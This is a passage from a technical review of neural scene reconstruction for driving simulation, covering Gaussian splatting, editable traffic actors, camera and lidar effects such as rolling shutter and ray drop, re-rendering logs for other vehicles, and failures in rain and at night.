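Gaussian splatting keeps the weighted sum but replaces the network with a long list of blobs, which are ellipsoids with soft edges. Each blob has a centre, three widths, an orientation, an opacity o and a set of colour coefficients. The 3×3 matrix V combines the widths and orientation.

To draw a blob, the renderer projects its centre onto the image and flattens its shape with V′ = J V Jᵀ. The matrix J is a straight-line approximation of the camera's projection near the blob's centre. At a pixel offset d from the projected centre, the blob's opacity is

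α = o · exp(−½ dᵀ V′⁻¹ d)

A blob with o = 0.8 therefore has an opacity of 0.8 at its centre and 0.49 one standard deviation away. The renderer sorts the blobs by depth and combines their colours with the same weights T_i α_i as before.

Rendering the blobs is fast partly because it skips empty space. A NeRF renderer has to query points along a ray to find surfaces, whereas the blob list already contains their positions. The work also suits graphics processors well because it can be done in parallel. The original method divides the image into tiles of 16 × 16 pixels, gives each tile the blobs that overlap it, and processes the tiles simultaneously.

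Splatting treats light less exactly than methods that trace rays. A ray can in principle continue from a wet road or a car's paintwork to whatever is reflected there, so the same calculation produces reflections, refraction and shadows. Splatting projects each blob straight onto the image, with no ray to follow further, so developers have to approximate these effects. The straight-line approximation also becomes less accurate towards the edges of wide-angle images. Newer variants trace rays through the blobs or through a mesh, but according to Lindström, it is still unclear whether the mesh-based ones can match splatting on driving data.

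Both kinds of scene usually store the light that left each surface during the drive, without separating the surface's own properties from the lighting. They therefore store a parked car's shadow as part of the road's color, and the shadow remains when an engineer deletes the car. UniSim also lacks an explicit lighting model, which Yang and colleagues list as future work.

Splatting also depends heavily on where the blobs start. The error in the rendered image can guide a blob over a short distance but rarely across a street, so the software periodically copies blobs where detail is missing, splits oversized ones and deletes those that have become transparent. In driving logs, lidar points provide good starting positions.

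### What makes driving data difficult

Researchers developed both methods largely on recordings in which a camera circles an object and captures it from all sides. A vehicle's sensors instead face outward from the middle of the scene. A typical driving clip lasts 10 to 20 seconds. The vehicle may cover more than 500 m in that time, and some visible buildings can be kilometres away.

A nearly straight path gives the software little information about depth. Objects straight ahead barely shift in the image as the vehicle approaches them, so a scene with the right colours at the wrong distances can reproduce every recorded frame. Yang and colleagues encountered this problem when they adapted Instant-NGP, a fast NeRF variant, for comparison with UniSim. The reconstructed scene matched the training images but contained floating particles and large gaps in the ground. They improved its geometry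 by adding lidar depth to the fit.

Lidar reaches a few hundred metres at most, so the background needs other techniques. UniSim models a box 120 m wide and 40 m high that extends 80 m beyond each end of the drive. It stores detail only near surfaces that the lidar hit, and uses a separate model for everything outside the box. Many splatting methods paint the sky and distant buildings onto a surrounding image. This takes little compute, but the distant buildings then no longer shift against each other as the vehicle moves. *SplatAD* (2024) preserves this shift by placing extra blobs beyond the lidar's range, at wider and wider intervals.

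Streets are harder to reconstruct when the recording vehicle is moving fast. At 30 m/s, a camera that takes ten images per second moves 3 m between them, and a roadside signpost may appear in only a few side-camera images. The sensors also move while they record each frame, so a method that assumes a single sensor position per frame produces a blurred reconstruction.

### Separating traffic from the street

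Both methods originally assumed that nothing in the scene moves. If the software reconstructs a motorway scene under that assumption, the car cutting in appears as a streak of translucent copies, because it is in a different place in every frame.

The standard remedy is to divide the scene into a fixed background and a set of actors. The software stores each actor in its own coordinates, as if it stood still in a showroom, and a pose matrix puts it into the world at each moment:

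p_world = T_actor(t) · p_actor

The matrix that places an actor in the world frame works like the one that converts the ego vehicle's sensor data to that frame. Its values come from the bounding boxes and tracks in the log. Even hand-drawn boxes are slightly inaccurate, which blurs the actor, so UniSim and SplatAD adjust the actor poses along with the other parameters during fitting.

This division makes the scene editable. To make the other car cut in 0.5 s earlier, the engineer replaces T_actor(t) with T_actor(t + 0.5 s), and the renderer draws the same car in its new position. The engineer can also delete the actor to remove the car, or give it a different pose sequence to move it into another lane.

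Edits can expose surfaces that no sensor recorded, such as the right side of a car that the ego vehicle saw only from the rear and left. UniSim uses a single network to generate the feature grids of all the actors, so that data from well-observed cars helps reconstruct poorly observed ones. It also assumes that a vehicle's left and right sides mirror each other. In a test on ten scenes, adding the shared network raised PSNR from 24.93 to 25.80 dB. The filled-in side is still a guess, which matters if a safety test depends on a detail visible only on that side, such as a flashing indicator.

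A single pose matrix can move and turn an object but not bend it. This works for cars and nearly works for cyclists. A walking pedestrian's arm is forward in one frame and back in the next, but the reconstruction has to fit both frames with one fixed shape. The average error is smallest when that shape is a faint smear covering both positions. In an example from Lindström's thesis, an object detector found a pedestrian in the recorded image but missed the blurred copy. If a simulated vehicle then hit the pedestrian, the crash would be a false alarm caused by the blur.

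Some methods give pedestrians a jointed body. OmniRe, a splatting method, keeps rigid boxes for vehicles but fits a standard digital human to each pedestrian and cyclist, with joint angles estimated from the video. This makes limbs sharper, and engineers can still move each person separately. However, the joint estimates are less accurate when a parked car hides someone's legs. The standard body also covers only ordinary shapes and gaits, so OmniRe uses a cruder model for someone pushing a pram or using a wheelchair.

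Time-varying methods let the blobs or the network's outputs change over time instead of modelling each actor separately. They need no boxes and can fit any motion, including a swinging arm or an opening door. However, they can reproduce the images without recovering the motion. For example, one blob can fade out while another fades in a metre further on, which matches the recorded frames but produces wrong images between them. Engineers also cannot move a car, because the model represents it only as thousands of unconnected changes.

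Lindström and colleagues compared two time-varying methods, DeSiRe-GS and AD-GS, with IDSplat, which treats each road user as a rigid object. They reduced the share of camera views available for training and measured PSNR on the moving objects alone:

| Views used for training | DeSiRe-GS | AD-GS | IDSplat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 22.97 dB | 22.33 dB | 26.35 dB |
| 50% | 27.34 dB | 26.85 dB | 28.74 dB |
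| 75% | 28.04 dB | 28.07 dB | 29.25 dB |
| 100% | 34.99 dB | 35.09 dB | 33.67 dB |

When the training set includes every view, the time-varying methods score higher because they are reproducing images they have already fitted. When frames are missing, the rigid-object methods score higher, by more than 3 dB when only a quarter of the views remain. An edited simulation always needs views that are missing from the log, so the upper rows are more relevant to safety testing.

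Lindström suggests combining the two approaches by using one pose matrix for an actor's overall movement and small time-dependent corrections for limbs and doors. He also points out that nobody has established how much of a pedestrian's gait a simulation must reproduce for perception and planning software to respond as it would to a real person.

### From UniSim to IDSplat

Four systems published between 2023 and 2025 show how current methods developed. The older ones are now mainly of historical interest, though researchers still use them as baselines.

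Waabi and the University of Toronto introduced UniSim in 2023. Earlier NeRF methods for traffic had mostly rendered views close to the recorded ones. UniSim combined the fixed background, editable actors, a camera and a lidar in one model, and its developers ran a complete driving system in the resulting simulation. They tested UniSim on PandaSet, which contains 103 eight-second drives from San Francisco, using the front camera and a rotating lidar. On the ten drives in the image comparison, UniSim reached a PSNR of 25.63 dB, against 24.03 dB for the adapted Instant-NGP and 20.74 dB for Neural Scene Graphs, an earlier method that also separated actors from the background.

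Fitting one scene with 31 actors took 1.67 hours on an NVIDIA A5000, a workstation graphics card. The finished scene rendered at 1.25 camera images and 11.76 lidar sweeps per second. At that speed, rendering the camera images for a vehicle with six cameras, each recording ten images per second, takes 48 seconds for every second of driving, not including the time needed to run the driving software.

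In 2024, researchers at Chalmers and Zenseact, a Swedish developer of driving software, published NeuRAD, which was still a NeRF but used a simpler network. It handled lidar and all the cameras around the vehicle, worked on several public datasets, and modelled sensor effects such as row-by-row image capture and missing lidar returns. Its known weaknesses include blurred pedestrians, thin objects that turn half-transparent in long night-time exposures, and floating artefacts where the sun or a headlight caused glare in the lens.

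Those weaknesses influence which recordings researchers choose to rebuild. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) chose 110 daytime drives without rain from the nuScenes dataset, fitted NeuRAD to them, and used the 26,478 resulting images to train perception models. Good results on those drives don't show how well the simulator would work for a wet motorway at night, where a safety engineer might most want to use it.

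SplatAD, from the same research group later in 2024, replaced the NeRF with Gaussian splatting. Earlier splatting methods for traffic could render only camera images, but SplatAD also renders lidar sweeps from the same Gaussian blobs. Each blob carries learned features that small networks turn into colour changes or lidar properties. On three driving datasets, SplatAD's PSNR on held-back views was up to 2 dB higher than that of earlier methods. It also rendered about ten times faster than NeRF-based systems and reached competitive quality within minutes of training. The faster rendering probably matters more than the higher PSNR, since a closed-loop test has to render every sensor again at every step.

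SplatAD still needs a box around every moving road user, and Lindström and colleagues tested how the source of those boxes affects its results. On eight drives from the Waymo Open Dataset, SplatAD scored 29.68 dB on moving objects with the dataset's annotations, but only 25.31 dB with boxes from CasTrack, a highly ranked automatic tracker. A fleet operator rebuilding thousands of unlabelled drives would get something like the lower score.

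IDSplat tries to do without the boxes. Given the name of a class, such as "car", a general-purpose vision model outlines each matching object throughout the video. The software transfers the outlines to the lidar points recorded closest in time, discarding points near the outline's edge because they often belong to the background. For each object, it then uses the lidar sweep with the most points on that object as a reference and aligns the other sweeps to it by matching visual features. A motion model smooths the resulting path and removes implausible jumps, and the fitting loop then refines the path.

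On the same eight drives, IDSplat scored 29.63 dB on moving objects, almost the same as SplatAD with human annotations. On a second set of Waymo drives, it scored 30.83 dB over whole images, compared with 30.80 dB for SplatAD. Its simulated point clouds were somewhat further from the real ones, with a distance score of 1.24 compared with 0.98 for SplatAD. IDSplat still needs lidar to place objects in space, and it treats pedestrians as rigid, so they still blur.

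The scores in this sequence rise from 25.63 to 30.83 dB, but progress can be measured only by comparing scores within one experiment, and these two come from different datasets with different cameras and held-back frames.

### Predicting a scene in a single pass

All four systems fit each drive from scratch, so every new stretch of road needs its own fit. At UniSim's speed, fitting 1,000 scenes would take one graphics card about 70 days. Fitting has since become faster, and engineers can reuse a finished scene for many edits and software releases, which spreads the computing time over many tests. They can also keep a library of reconstructed vehicles and insert them into any background.

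Single-pass, or feed-forward, models do most of that work during training. A network trains on many drives, then predicts the blobs for a new drive directly from its images. NVIDIA's *Instant NuRec* (July 2026) produces scenes in the same layered format as the company's fitted reconstructions, so the NuRec renderer and the AlpaSim simulator can load them without changes.

NVIDIA followed it in October with *Foundation4D* (2026). The model uses images from six cameras to predict the vehicle's path, the depth of each pixel, boxes around other road users, a map of occupied space, and a scene made of Gaussian blobs. It creates one blob for each point on a grid over the image and places the blob along the camera ray at the predicted depth. The boxes, linked into tracks, determine which blobs move with which car. Training used about 695 hours of NVIDIA's own recordings and took 27 days.

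On 99 test clips, Foundation4D reached 23.94 dB, against 22.66 dB for Instant NuRec. Foundation4D estimated the vehicle's path itself, while Instant NuRec received the true path. Foundation4D also had a sixth camera, so the comparison is between complete systems. Some of the scored frames had also been given to the models as input.

Nearly all of Foundation4D's gain came from roads, buildings and other fixed surroundings. On vehicles and other movable objects, both models scored about 20 dB. When rendering frames from after their input ended, Foundation4D fell to 15.84 dB on those objects and Instant NuRec to 17.71 dB. This matters for cut-in tests, which depend mostly on the traffic.

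Foundation4D also detects distant road users poorly. Its detection score for the main classes of road user was 52% within 64 m of the vehicle but only 11% between 108 and 200 m. At 30 m/s, a vehicle covers 108 m in 3.6 seconds. If the model misses a distant car, that car's blobs stay in the fixed background, where they can leave a ghost on the road and engineers can't move them.

A forward pass took between 9.7 and 19.8 seconds on an H100, a data-centre processor, depending on the number of input frames. The longest input covers about 3.1 seconds of driving when it uses every second frame of a 30-frame-per-second recording. These times exclude loading the data and rendering images. A forward pass is still far faster than a fit that takes hours, but the model doesn't compare its scene with the recording and correct it, so a blob placed at the wrong depth stays there.

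NVIDIA also uses the model's output as the starting point for an ordinary fit. In a version of NuRec that works without lidar, Foundation4D supplies the camera path, the depth and the tracks, and the fitting loop then corrects the scene against the recorded images. The time per clip dropped from 16.0 to 3.7 hours. In separate measurements, depth estimation became 8 times faster and camera-position estimation almost 9 times faster. Cameras, software and hardware also changed between the two releases, so the model may not account for all of the speedup.

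The Foundation4D experiments compare its scenes only with those of another single-pass model, so they do not show how far the scenes fall short of a full fit on the same drives. In his May 2026 thesis, Lindström judged that single-pass methods did not yet consistently match fitted scenes but that the gap was narrowing. Two papers from November extend the approach. *FreeForward4D* (2026) reconstructs moving scenes from ordinary colour video alone, without the dataset's camera poses, lidar or boxes in training or in use. *IGRecon4D* (2026) concentrates on moving objects, because existing single-pass methods still struggle in complex traffic to get the geometry right, keep the cameras consistent with each other and locate the road users at the same time.

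Generative world models skip reconstruction and produce sensor data, usually video, from patterns learned across many drives. They can show a street in snow or at dusk even if the log contains neither. But they have no underlying 3D scene to keep the geometry consistent between cameras and over time, and most produce no lidar data. An engineer can request that another car cut in 0.5 seconds earlier, but the model provides no pose matrix to set and no exact position to check afterwards.

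## Simulating cameras and lidar, including on a different vehicle

A renderer that ignores how real sensors work will give the driving system unfamiliar data, even if every surface in the reconstructed scene is in the right place. Lenses make straight lines look curved, many cameras read their images row by row, and lidars get no echo from some surfaces.

Ignoring sensor effects also damages the reconstructed scene. The fitting software adjusts the scene to reduce every difference between rendered and recorded data, so, as Lindström points out, any sensor effect that the renderer leaves out gets built into the scene. For example, a signpost that leans in the recorded image because the camera was moving can become blurred in the model.

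### Lenses, colour and motion blur

The simplest camera model is a pinhole, which keeps straight lines straight. Wide-angle lenses bend them, most strongly near the edge of the image. A renderer that follows rays can reproduce the bend by changing each ray's direction. Gaussian splatting uses a linear approximation of the projection, which is less accurate for these lenses. Engineers can straighten the recorded images before fitting the scene, but the driving system under test may still be designed for bent ones.

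Cameras on the same vehicle also differ in exposure, white balance and image processing. A white van may look bluish in the front camera and yellowish in a side camera, and a single stored colour cannot match both. Tonderski, Lindström and colleagues (2024), in *NeuRAD*, gave each camera an appearance embedding, a short list of learned numbers that adjusts the colours of its rendered images. *SplatAD* makes the adjustment with

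I = M ⊙ F + b

where F is the blended colour of the blobs and I is the final image. M scales the colour and b shifts it, separately at each pixel. A small network predicts both from the blobs' learned features, the viewing direction and the camera's embedding.

Engineers can also swap embeddings to render a view with the colours of another camera on the vehicle. But each camera has only one embedding for the whole drive, so if the camera raises its exposure on entering a tunnel, the fitting software has to account for the change in some other way.

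Motion blur occurs because a pixel collects light throughout the exposure. At 20 m/s, a side camera with a 5 ms exposure moves 0.1 m while the shutter is open. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, that smears a pole 10 m away across 10 pixels. A renderer that draws a single instant produces a sharper pole than the real camera would, which may make the pole easier to detect and so give false confidence. Averaging several renderings across the exposure reproduces the blur but takes several times as much computation.

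### Rolling shutter

Suppose the same side camera takes 20 ms to read an image from top to bottom and moves 0.4 m in that time. A vertical pole that is 10 m away and spans the image then leans by 1,000 × 0.4 / 10 = 40 pixels. A renderer that uses one camera position for the whole image draws the pole upright.

Ray-based methods handle this by giving each ray its own time and starting point. Tonderski and colleagues also move the other road users to where they were at that time. A splatting renderer would have to project every blob again for every row, which is too slow. SplatAD projects each blob once, then shifts it across the image at an estimated velocity:

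v_I = J_I(−ω_C × μ_C − v_C + v_dyn)

- v_I is the blob's velocity in the image, in pixels per second.
- μ_C is the position of the blob's centre relative to the camera.
- v_C and ω_C are the camera's linear and angular velocities. Both camera terms are negative because the scenery appears to move the opposite way to the camera.
- v_dyn is the velocity that the blob gets from the road user it belongs to, including any turning. It is zero for the background.
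- J_I, the Jacobian of the projection, converts metres per second at the blob's position into pixels per second.

For the pole, J_I is 1,000 / 10 = 100 pixels per metre, so v_I is 2,000 pixels per second, opposite to the direction of travel. The renderer multiplies v_I by each row's time relative to the middle of the readout, which runs from −10 ms at the top to +10 ms at the bottom. This shifts the top and foot of the pole 20 pixels in opposite directions, producing the 40-pixel lean. For a car driving alongside at the same speed, v_dyn equals v_C, so the two terms cancel and the car stays upright while the lamp posts behind it lean.

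Lindström notes that the formula is limited by two assumptions: velocity is constant during the readout, and J_I stays the same throughout the blob's movement. Assuming constant velocity is usually safe, because braking at 10 m/s² shifts the camera only half a millimetre from its predicted position in 10 ms. However, a pothole can tilt the camera abruptly.

The fixed J_I causes larger errors for objects close to the vehicle. For example, if a forward-facing camera is moving at 20 m/s and a post is 5 m ahead and 3 m to the side, the post should be 625 pixels from the centre of the image 10 milliseconds later, and the formula puts it at 624. If the post starts 1 m ahead and 1 m to the side, it should be at 1,250 pixels, but the formula puts it at 1,200. An error of 50 pixels could matter in a parking test but would hardly matter on a motorway.

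The renderer also needs the readout time. According to the supplementary material for *NeuRAD* (2024), the datasets do not give times for individual image rows, so the team estimated the readout time by hand. SplatAD learns a correction for the gap between an image's timestamp and the true middle of its exposure.

3DGUT, a splatting method that NVIDIA researchers introduced in 2024, handles both lens distortion and rolling shutter. It represents each blob by seven points: the centre and one point on either side of it along each of the blob's three axes. The software projects all seven through the full camera model, including the lens distortion, and uses their positions in the image to calculate the blob's outline. Because this replaces J_I, the outline remains accurate for fisheye lenses. The renderer uses the outline only to find which pixels the blob might affect, then calculates the blob's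 opacity along each pixel's ray.

For a rolling-shutter camera, 3DGUT projects each of the seven points from the camera's position when it read the row the point lands on. That row depends on the camera's position, which in turn depends on the row, so the software starts with a guess and refines it by repeating the projection.

*Unified Sensor Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents XSIM, which extends 3DGUT to rotating lidars. These lidars pose an additional problem at the angle where each sweep begins and ends. Directions on either side of that angle are next to each other in space, but the lidar measures them about 100 ms apart, and the recorded angle jumps from 360 degrees to 0. A moving car there can therefore appear at both ends of the sweep, in slightly different positions. XSIM models the jump explicitly.

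### Lidar beams and echoes

A typical rotating lidar has a column of 16 to 128 lasers at fixed vertical angles, often packed more closely where detail matters most. The spacing determines how many points land on a distant car. At 100 m, lasers 0.2 degrees apart produce rows of points 0.35 m apart, so about four rows land on a car 1.5 m tall. With a spacing of 1 degree, the rows are 1.75 m apart and may all miss the car.

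SplatAD describes each blob's position by its horizontal angle, vertical angle and distance from the lidar, and renders only the directions in which the lidar fires. Its developers compared this with a workaround for camera-only splatting methods, which renders depth images from six virtual cameras and reads the lidar distances from them. On the PandaSet dataset, SplatAD rendered 19.5 million rays per second, against 0.2 million for the workaround. Its median squared depth error was 0.01, against 2.88 for the best camera-only method. The camera-only methods were not designed for lidar, so the result mostly shows that a depth image is a poor substitute for a lidar model.

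A laser beam also widens with distance. If it spreads by 3 milliradians, it is 0.3 m across at 100 m and can hit both a signpost and the hedge behind it, while an infinitely thin simulated ray hits only one of them. Tonderski and colleagues model each ray as a widening pyramid with cross-section

A = r_h · r_v · τ²

where r_h and r_v are the horizontal and vertical spread in radians and τ is the distance. NeuRAD stores the scene in several grids, from coarse to fine, and gives each grid the weight

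w = min(1, cell size / V^(1/3))

where V is the volume of the stretch of pyramid around the sample point. At 100 m, a stretch 0.3 m long has a volume of 0.027 m³, and the cube root of that is 0.3 m. A grid with 5 cm cells therefore gets a weight of one sixth, so details too fine for the beam to distinguish have little influence. The same method works for camera pixels, which also cover a larger area at greater distances. SplatAD gets a similar effect by widening each blob to match the beam.

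When a beam hits two surfaces, a real lidar may report two echoes. NeuRAD models only one, because the five datasets its developers used contain no second echoes. The simulator must therefore report a single distance, and averaging can place the point in mid-air, as it did at 22.4 m for the ray that grazed the edge of the car cutting in. SplatAD uses the average during fitting but a median when it generates data. The median is the distance to the first blob, counting outwards from the lidar, beyond which less than half the light remains. For the same ray, 90% of the light gets past the haze but only 36% gets past the car's edge, so SplatAD reports 20 m.

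This choice has a large effect on the point clouds. *SplatAD* reports that going back to averaging raised the Chamfer distance from 2.4 to 4.9. This distance adds up the gaps between each simulated point and the nearest real one, and between each real point and the nearest simulated one.

The lidar also records the strength of each echo, called its intensity. Driving systems use intensity to find lane markings, since paint is almost level with the asphalt and hard to distinguish by shape. NeuRAD and SplatAD predict intensity with small networks trained on the recorded drive. The networks don't learn the paint's reflectivity separately from the effects of angle and distance, so their predictions are least reliable at angles and distances that the drive did not include.

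Both methods reuse the camera's rendering sum for lidar, but a laser pulse travels out and back. If a thin layer of haze lets through 90% of the light on its way to a camera, only 81% of a laser pulse's light gets through both ways. Lindström notes that the standard sum leaves out the return journey, though researchers have studied it in some specialised lidar simulators.

### Pulses that do not come back

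Many lidar pulses produce no recorded return. Some go into the sky, some pass through a car window, and others bounce off a wet road or a mirror. A distant road surface may also reflect too little light for the sensor to detect. A simulator that returns a point for every pulse gives the driving system more points than the real lidar would, such as points that fill in a car's windows where there should be gaps.

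In LiDARsim (2020), Manivasagam and colleagues combined geometry with learning to simulate lidar. They built 3D models of streets and vehicles from recorded lidar data, then simulated each sweep by sending rays into the virtual scene and calculating where they hit. A neural network trained on real sweeps predicted which hits the sensor would have missed, an effect called ray drop, and the software deleted them. LiDARsim is now mainly of historical interest, but later methods still learn ray drop from data because it depends partly on detection software inside the sensor, which manufacturers often keep secret.

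NeuRAD predicts the probability of ray drop from the same features it uses for intensity. Training this prediction requires knowing which pulses failed to return, but a log usually lists only those that did. The supplementary material for *NeuRAD* describes how the team identified the missing pulses. They first reversed the correction for the vehicle's motion to recover the direction of each recorded pulse as it left the sensor. They then assigned each point to a laser, divided that laser's full turn into equal steps, and counted any step without a point as a dropped pulse. PandaSet does not record which laser produced each point, so the team inferred it from the vertical angles.

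In the PandaSet test with a front camera and lidar, NeuRAD classified 96.2% of pulses correctly as returned or dropped. The NeuRAD team's own version of UniSim has no ray-drop model and counts a pulse as dropped only if the predicted distance exceeds the lidar's range. It still reached 91.0%, presumably because pulses into open sky are easy to classify. NeuRAD's ray-drop model removed more than half of that version's errors, which probably include many of the difficult cases on glass and distant road surfaces.

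Real ray drop also varies between sweeps, so a surface near the detection limit may return a pulse in one sweep and not in the next, even if nothing has moved. A simulator that drops every ray whose drop probability exceeds a fixed threshold gives the same result each time, so an object that flickers in the real data appears in every simulated sweep or in none.

The lidar's movement also complicates the fitting. Correcting a sweep for the vehicle's motion puts the points in the right places, but a surface that was visible when the laser fired may be hidden from the single position assigned to the whole sweep. The fitting software then treats whatever stands in between as empty space, and can wrongly leave a hole in the reconstruction of a parked car. NeuRAD avoids this by starting each ray from the lidar's position when that ray was fired. SplatAD adjusts each blob's angles with a lidar version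 of its rolling-shutter formula and also corrects its distance. If an object approaches at 20 m/s, its distance changes by 1 m between the middle and the end of a 100 ms sweep.

### How much each effect contributes

Both teams removed parts of their systems one at a time and measured the change in image quality on withheld frames. Tonderski and colleagues averaged their results over 20 drives from five datasets, and the SplatAD team over three datasets.

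| Part removed | Loss of PSNR in NeuRAD | Loss of PSNR in SplatAD |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling shutter | 0.49 dB | 0.12 dB (camera only); 0.19 dB (lidar only) |
| Width of pixels and beams | 1.14 dB | 0.12 dB |
| Differences between cameras | 1.76 dB | 0.28 dB |
| Lidar pulses without a return | 1.90 dB | No result |

The two columns come from different drives and different designs, so they do not show which system handles an effect better. Leaving out dropped lidar pulses worsened NeuRAD's score the most, even though the score measures camera images. This is probably because a pulse with no return is also evidence of empty space. NeuRAD penalises any material along such a ray up to the lidar's maximum range. Without that penalty, the fitting software can more easily fill the air with haze that happens to match the recorded images.

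Ignoring rolling shutter has a small effect on the average score but can badly blur individual objects. In a high-speed example from Tonderski and colleagues, a roadside pole seen by a side camera was badly blurred when the model ignored the effect. Correcting only the lidar helped a little, but the pole became sharp only when they corrected both the camera and the lidar. A pole covers few pixels, so blurring it hardly changes PSNR, but a vehicle that fails to detect the pole may hit it.

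A change that improves the simulation of one sensor can make another's worse. SplatAD reports a test without the widening of blobs to match pixels and beams. A score for visible differences between images worsened from 0.254 to 0.281, but the lidar's Chamfer distance improved from 2.4 to 1.7. Developers who tune a simulator on images alone may therefore make its lidar data less accurate.

### Rendering a log for another vehicle

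A carmaker with thousands of drives recorded by an SUV may want to reuse them to test a small car with lower cameras, or next year's model with a new lidar. Part of this is straightforward calculation. Engineers keep the street and traffic the same, replace the matrix that gives each sensor's position and orientation on the vehicle, and enter the new lens model or the new lidar's beam angles and firing times.

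Other parts depend on information that the first vehicle never recorded. A lorry's camera, 2.5 m above the road, looks down on car roofs that a low car's camera could not see. Simulating a telephoto camera requires finer detail than a wide-angle camera recorded. The log may contain that detail for a road sign that the vehicle drove closer to a few seconds later, but not for a car that stayed 100 m ahead throughout the drive. If a headlight turned a patch of the image pure white, no calculation can recover the patch's true brightness, which is needed to simulate a camera that copes better with strong light.

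Simulating a different lidar is harder because the intensity and ray-drop networks learn the behaviour of a single sensor. A more powerful lidar would get returns from some surfaces where the old one got none. Lidars also use different wavelengths, and a coat or a painted bumper may reflect one wavelength much better than another. Changing only the beam angles reproduces the new lidar's scan pattern but keeps the old lidar's sensitivity.

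To test a different mounting height, Tonderski and colleagues raised the sensors on the PandaSet vehicle by 1 m in simulation. They had no real images from that height, so they used FID, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images. With all six cameras, NeuRAD's FID rose from 45.5 to 91.3, where lower is better. Some increase is expected, because real images taken from 1 m higher would also differ from the originals. *SplatAD* reports a related score on a different scale. SplatAD did better than NeuRAD at the original height, with 276 against 377, but worse 1 m higher, with 613 against 571. The simulator that works better for the original vehicle may therefore not work better for a taller one.

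In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) used the CARLA simulator to obtain the missing reference images. The Mercedes-Benz-led team recorded each scene simultaneously with six cameras placed as on an SUV and six placed as on a subcompact car, 50 cm lower and closer together. They reconstructed the scenes from the SUV images with an extended version of NeuRAD, rendered the subcompact's views and compared them with the true ones. PSNR was 28.37 dB for the SUV's views and 25.48 dB for the subcompact's, which means the squared error was nearly twice as large for the subcompact's views.

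They then trained six object detectors on different sets of images and tested them all on true subcompact images. The scores are mean average precision, a detection score from 0 to 100:

| Detector | Trained on true subcompact images | Trained on SUV images | Trained on rendered subcompact images |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |
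| Average of all six | 50.3 | 31.8 | 42.5 |

On average, rendering recovered more than half of the detection performance lost by changing vehicles. The gain ranged from 27.5 points for StreamPETR to 0.1 for BEVDet, so a carmaker cannot assume that rendered images will help its own detector just because they helped another one.

The experiment is a better guide to training detectors than to safety testing. A safety engineer needs to know whether a detector trained on real images from the new vehicle performs the same on rendered images as on real ones, and Embacher and colleagues did not test this. Their scenes also came from a simulator that gave the exact position of every car. Real logs contain calibration and tracking errors, which would probably make the results worse.

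### From a dashcam to eight cameras and a lidar

Dashcam videos contain many crashes and near misses that a test fleet would rarely record. But they come from a single camera, often with unknown optics, and include no lidar data. *Sensor2Sensor* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Waymo, describes a generative model that turns such a video into simulated output from the eight cameras and a lidar on a Waymo vehicle.

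To train the model, the team needed dashcam images paired with Waymo sensor data from the same place and moment. No such collection existed, so they made one from their own logs. They reconstructed about 100,000 ten-second scenes with Gaussian splatting and rendered each from the position of an imaginary dashcam, varying the focal length, lens distortion, mounting position and tilt to imitate devices on the market. In training, the model received the rendered views as input, with the matching real recordings from the Waymo vehicle as the target output, so it learned to imitate real sensor data rather than the renderer's flaws.

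The model is a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into images and lidar data. It treats the dashcam image as a known ninth view alongside the eight it generates. For each lidar direction, it generates a distance, an intensity, a measure of how stretched the echo is, and whether there was a return, so it learns ray drop along with the other values. It generates video frame by frame, using its previous output as a guide. Small errors accumulate this way, so the team also trained the model on its own imperfect output.

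For the main test, they used 1,000 three-second sequences from a real camera on the front-left bumper of a Waymo vehicle, with the vehicle's roof cameras and lidar as the reference. They compared the model with X-Drive, an earlier generator that they adapted to the task:

| Measure | Sensor2Sensor | X-Drive |
|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 6.47 | 8.30 |
| PSNR (higher is better) | 19.06 dB | 18.61 dB |
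| Lidar Chamfer distance (lower is better) | 8.68 | 10.02 |

A PSNR of 19 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 11% of the full brightness range. This large error is partly unavoidable because a front-facing camera does not record what is behind the vehicle. The model has to generate that part of the scene, and even a plausible result lowers PSNR if it differs from the real one. FID measures how realistic the images are, regardless of whether they match the actual street. The good FID and low PSNR therefore suggest that the images look real but often differ from what was there.

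The bumper camera was also an easier case than a stranger's dashcam, because the team knew its exact position and had synchronised it with the other sensors. Real dashcam videos had no reference data, so 26 people ranked the outputs of three models for realism and agreement with the input. They ranked Sensor2Sensor first in 83% of image comparisons and 68% of lidar comparisons, ahead of X-Drive and a simpler version of Sensor2Sensor. Without reference data, however, they could not tell whether the generated scenes were correct about details such as whether there was a car in the next lane.

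Wang and colleagues also ran a vehicle detector and an image-labelling model on the generated data and described the results as comparable to those on real data, but they showed only example images and gave no scores. A crash video converted this way can give engineers a realistic new test case, but it cannot show whether a Waymo vehicle would have avoided that crash, because the model may have invented the traffic behind or beside the vehicle that determines whether braking or swerving was safe.

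### Rain, spray, dirt and night

The reconstruction methods assume that surfaces stay in place or move with a tracked road user, and that the air between them is clear. Tonderski and colleagues acknowledge that many of NeuRAD's assumptions fail in heavy rain or snow. Because a raindrop appears in one frame and is gone in the next, the fitting software may average it away, which makes the air clearer in the simulation than on the real drive, or turn it into a translucent speck that hangs over the road.

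Spray is a particular problem for cut-in tests on a wet motorway. It hides the car's outline from the camera and can reflect lidar pulses, so the perception software may detect the car late or report an object that isn't there. Spray is not part of the road or the car's rigid body. If the simulation software stores it as part of the car, the same cloud follows the car even when an engineer slows it to walking pace.

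Water on the road also reflects light, and the fitting software may model a tail light's reflection as a second light below the road surface. The result looks right from the recorded path but shifts incorrectly when viewed from elsewhere. A ray-drop network can learn the gaps that a wet road leaves in the lidar data from one drive, but it cannot turn a dry recording into a wet one, because the dry log contains no examples of how water changes the returns.

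Dirt on a lens or lidar window moves with the vehicle, so the software can't match it to a fixed point in the street and may leave smears in the air along the recorded path. To test a dirty sensor, engineers can add the dirt as a separate layer over clean simulated data, but they need a measured model of how that dirt blocks or scatters light.

At night, long exposures cause the half-transparent poles and glare artefacts already known from NeuRAD. The ego vehicle's headlights are also a problem, because they light a patch of road that moves with the vehicle, while the scene stores a colour for each part of the road. If the simulated vehicle brakes earlier than the real one did, the bright patch should stay further back, but without a separate lighting model the road keeps the brightness it had in the recording.

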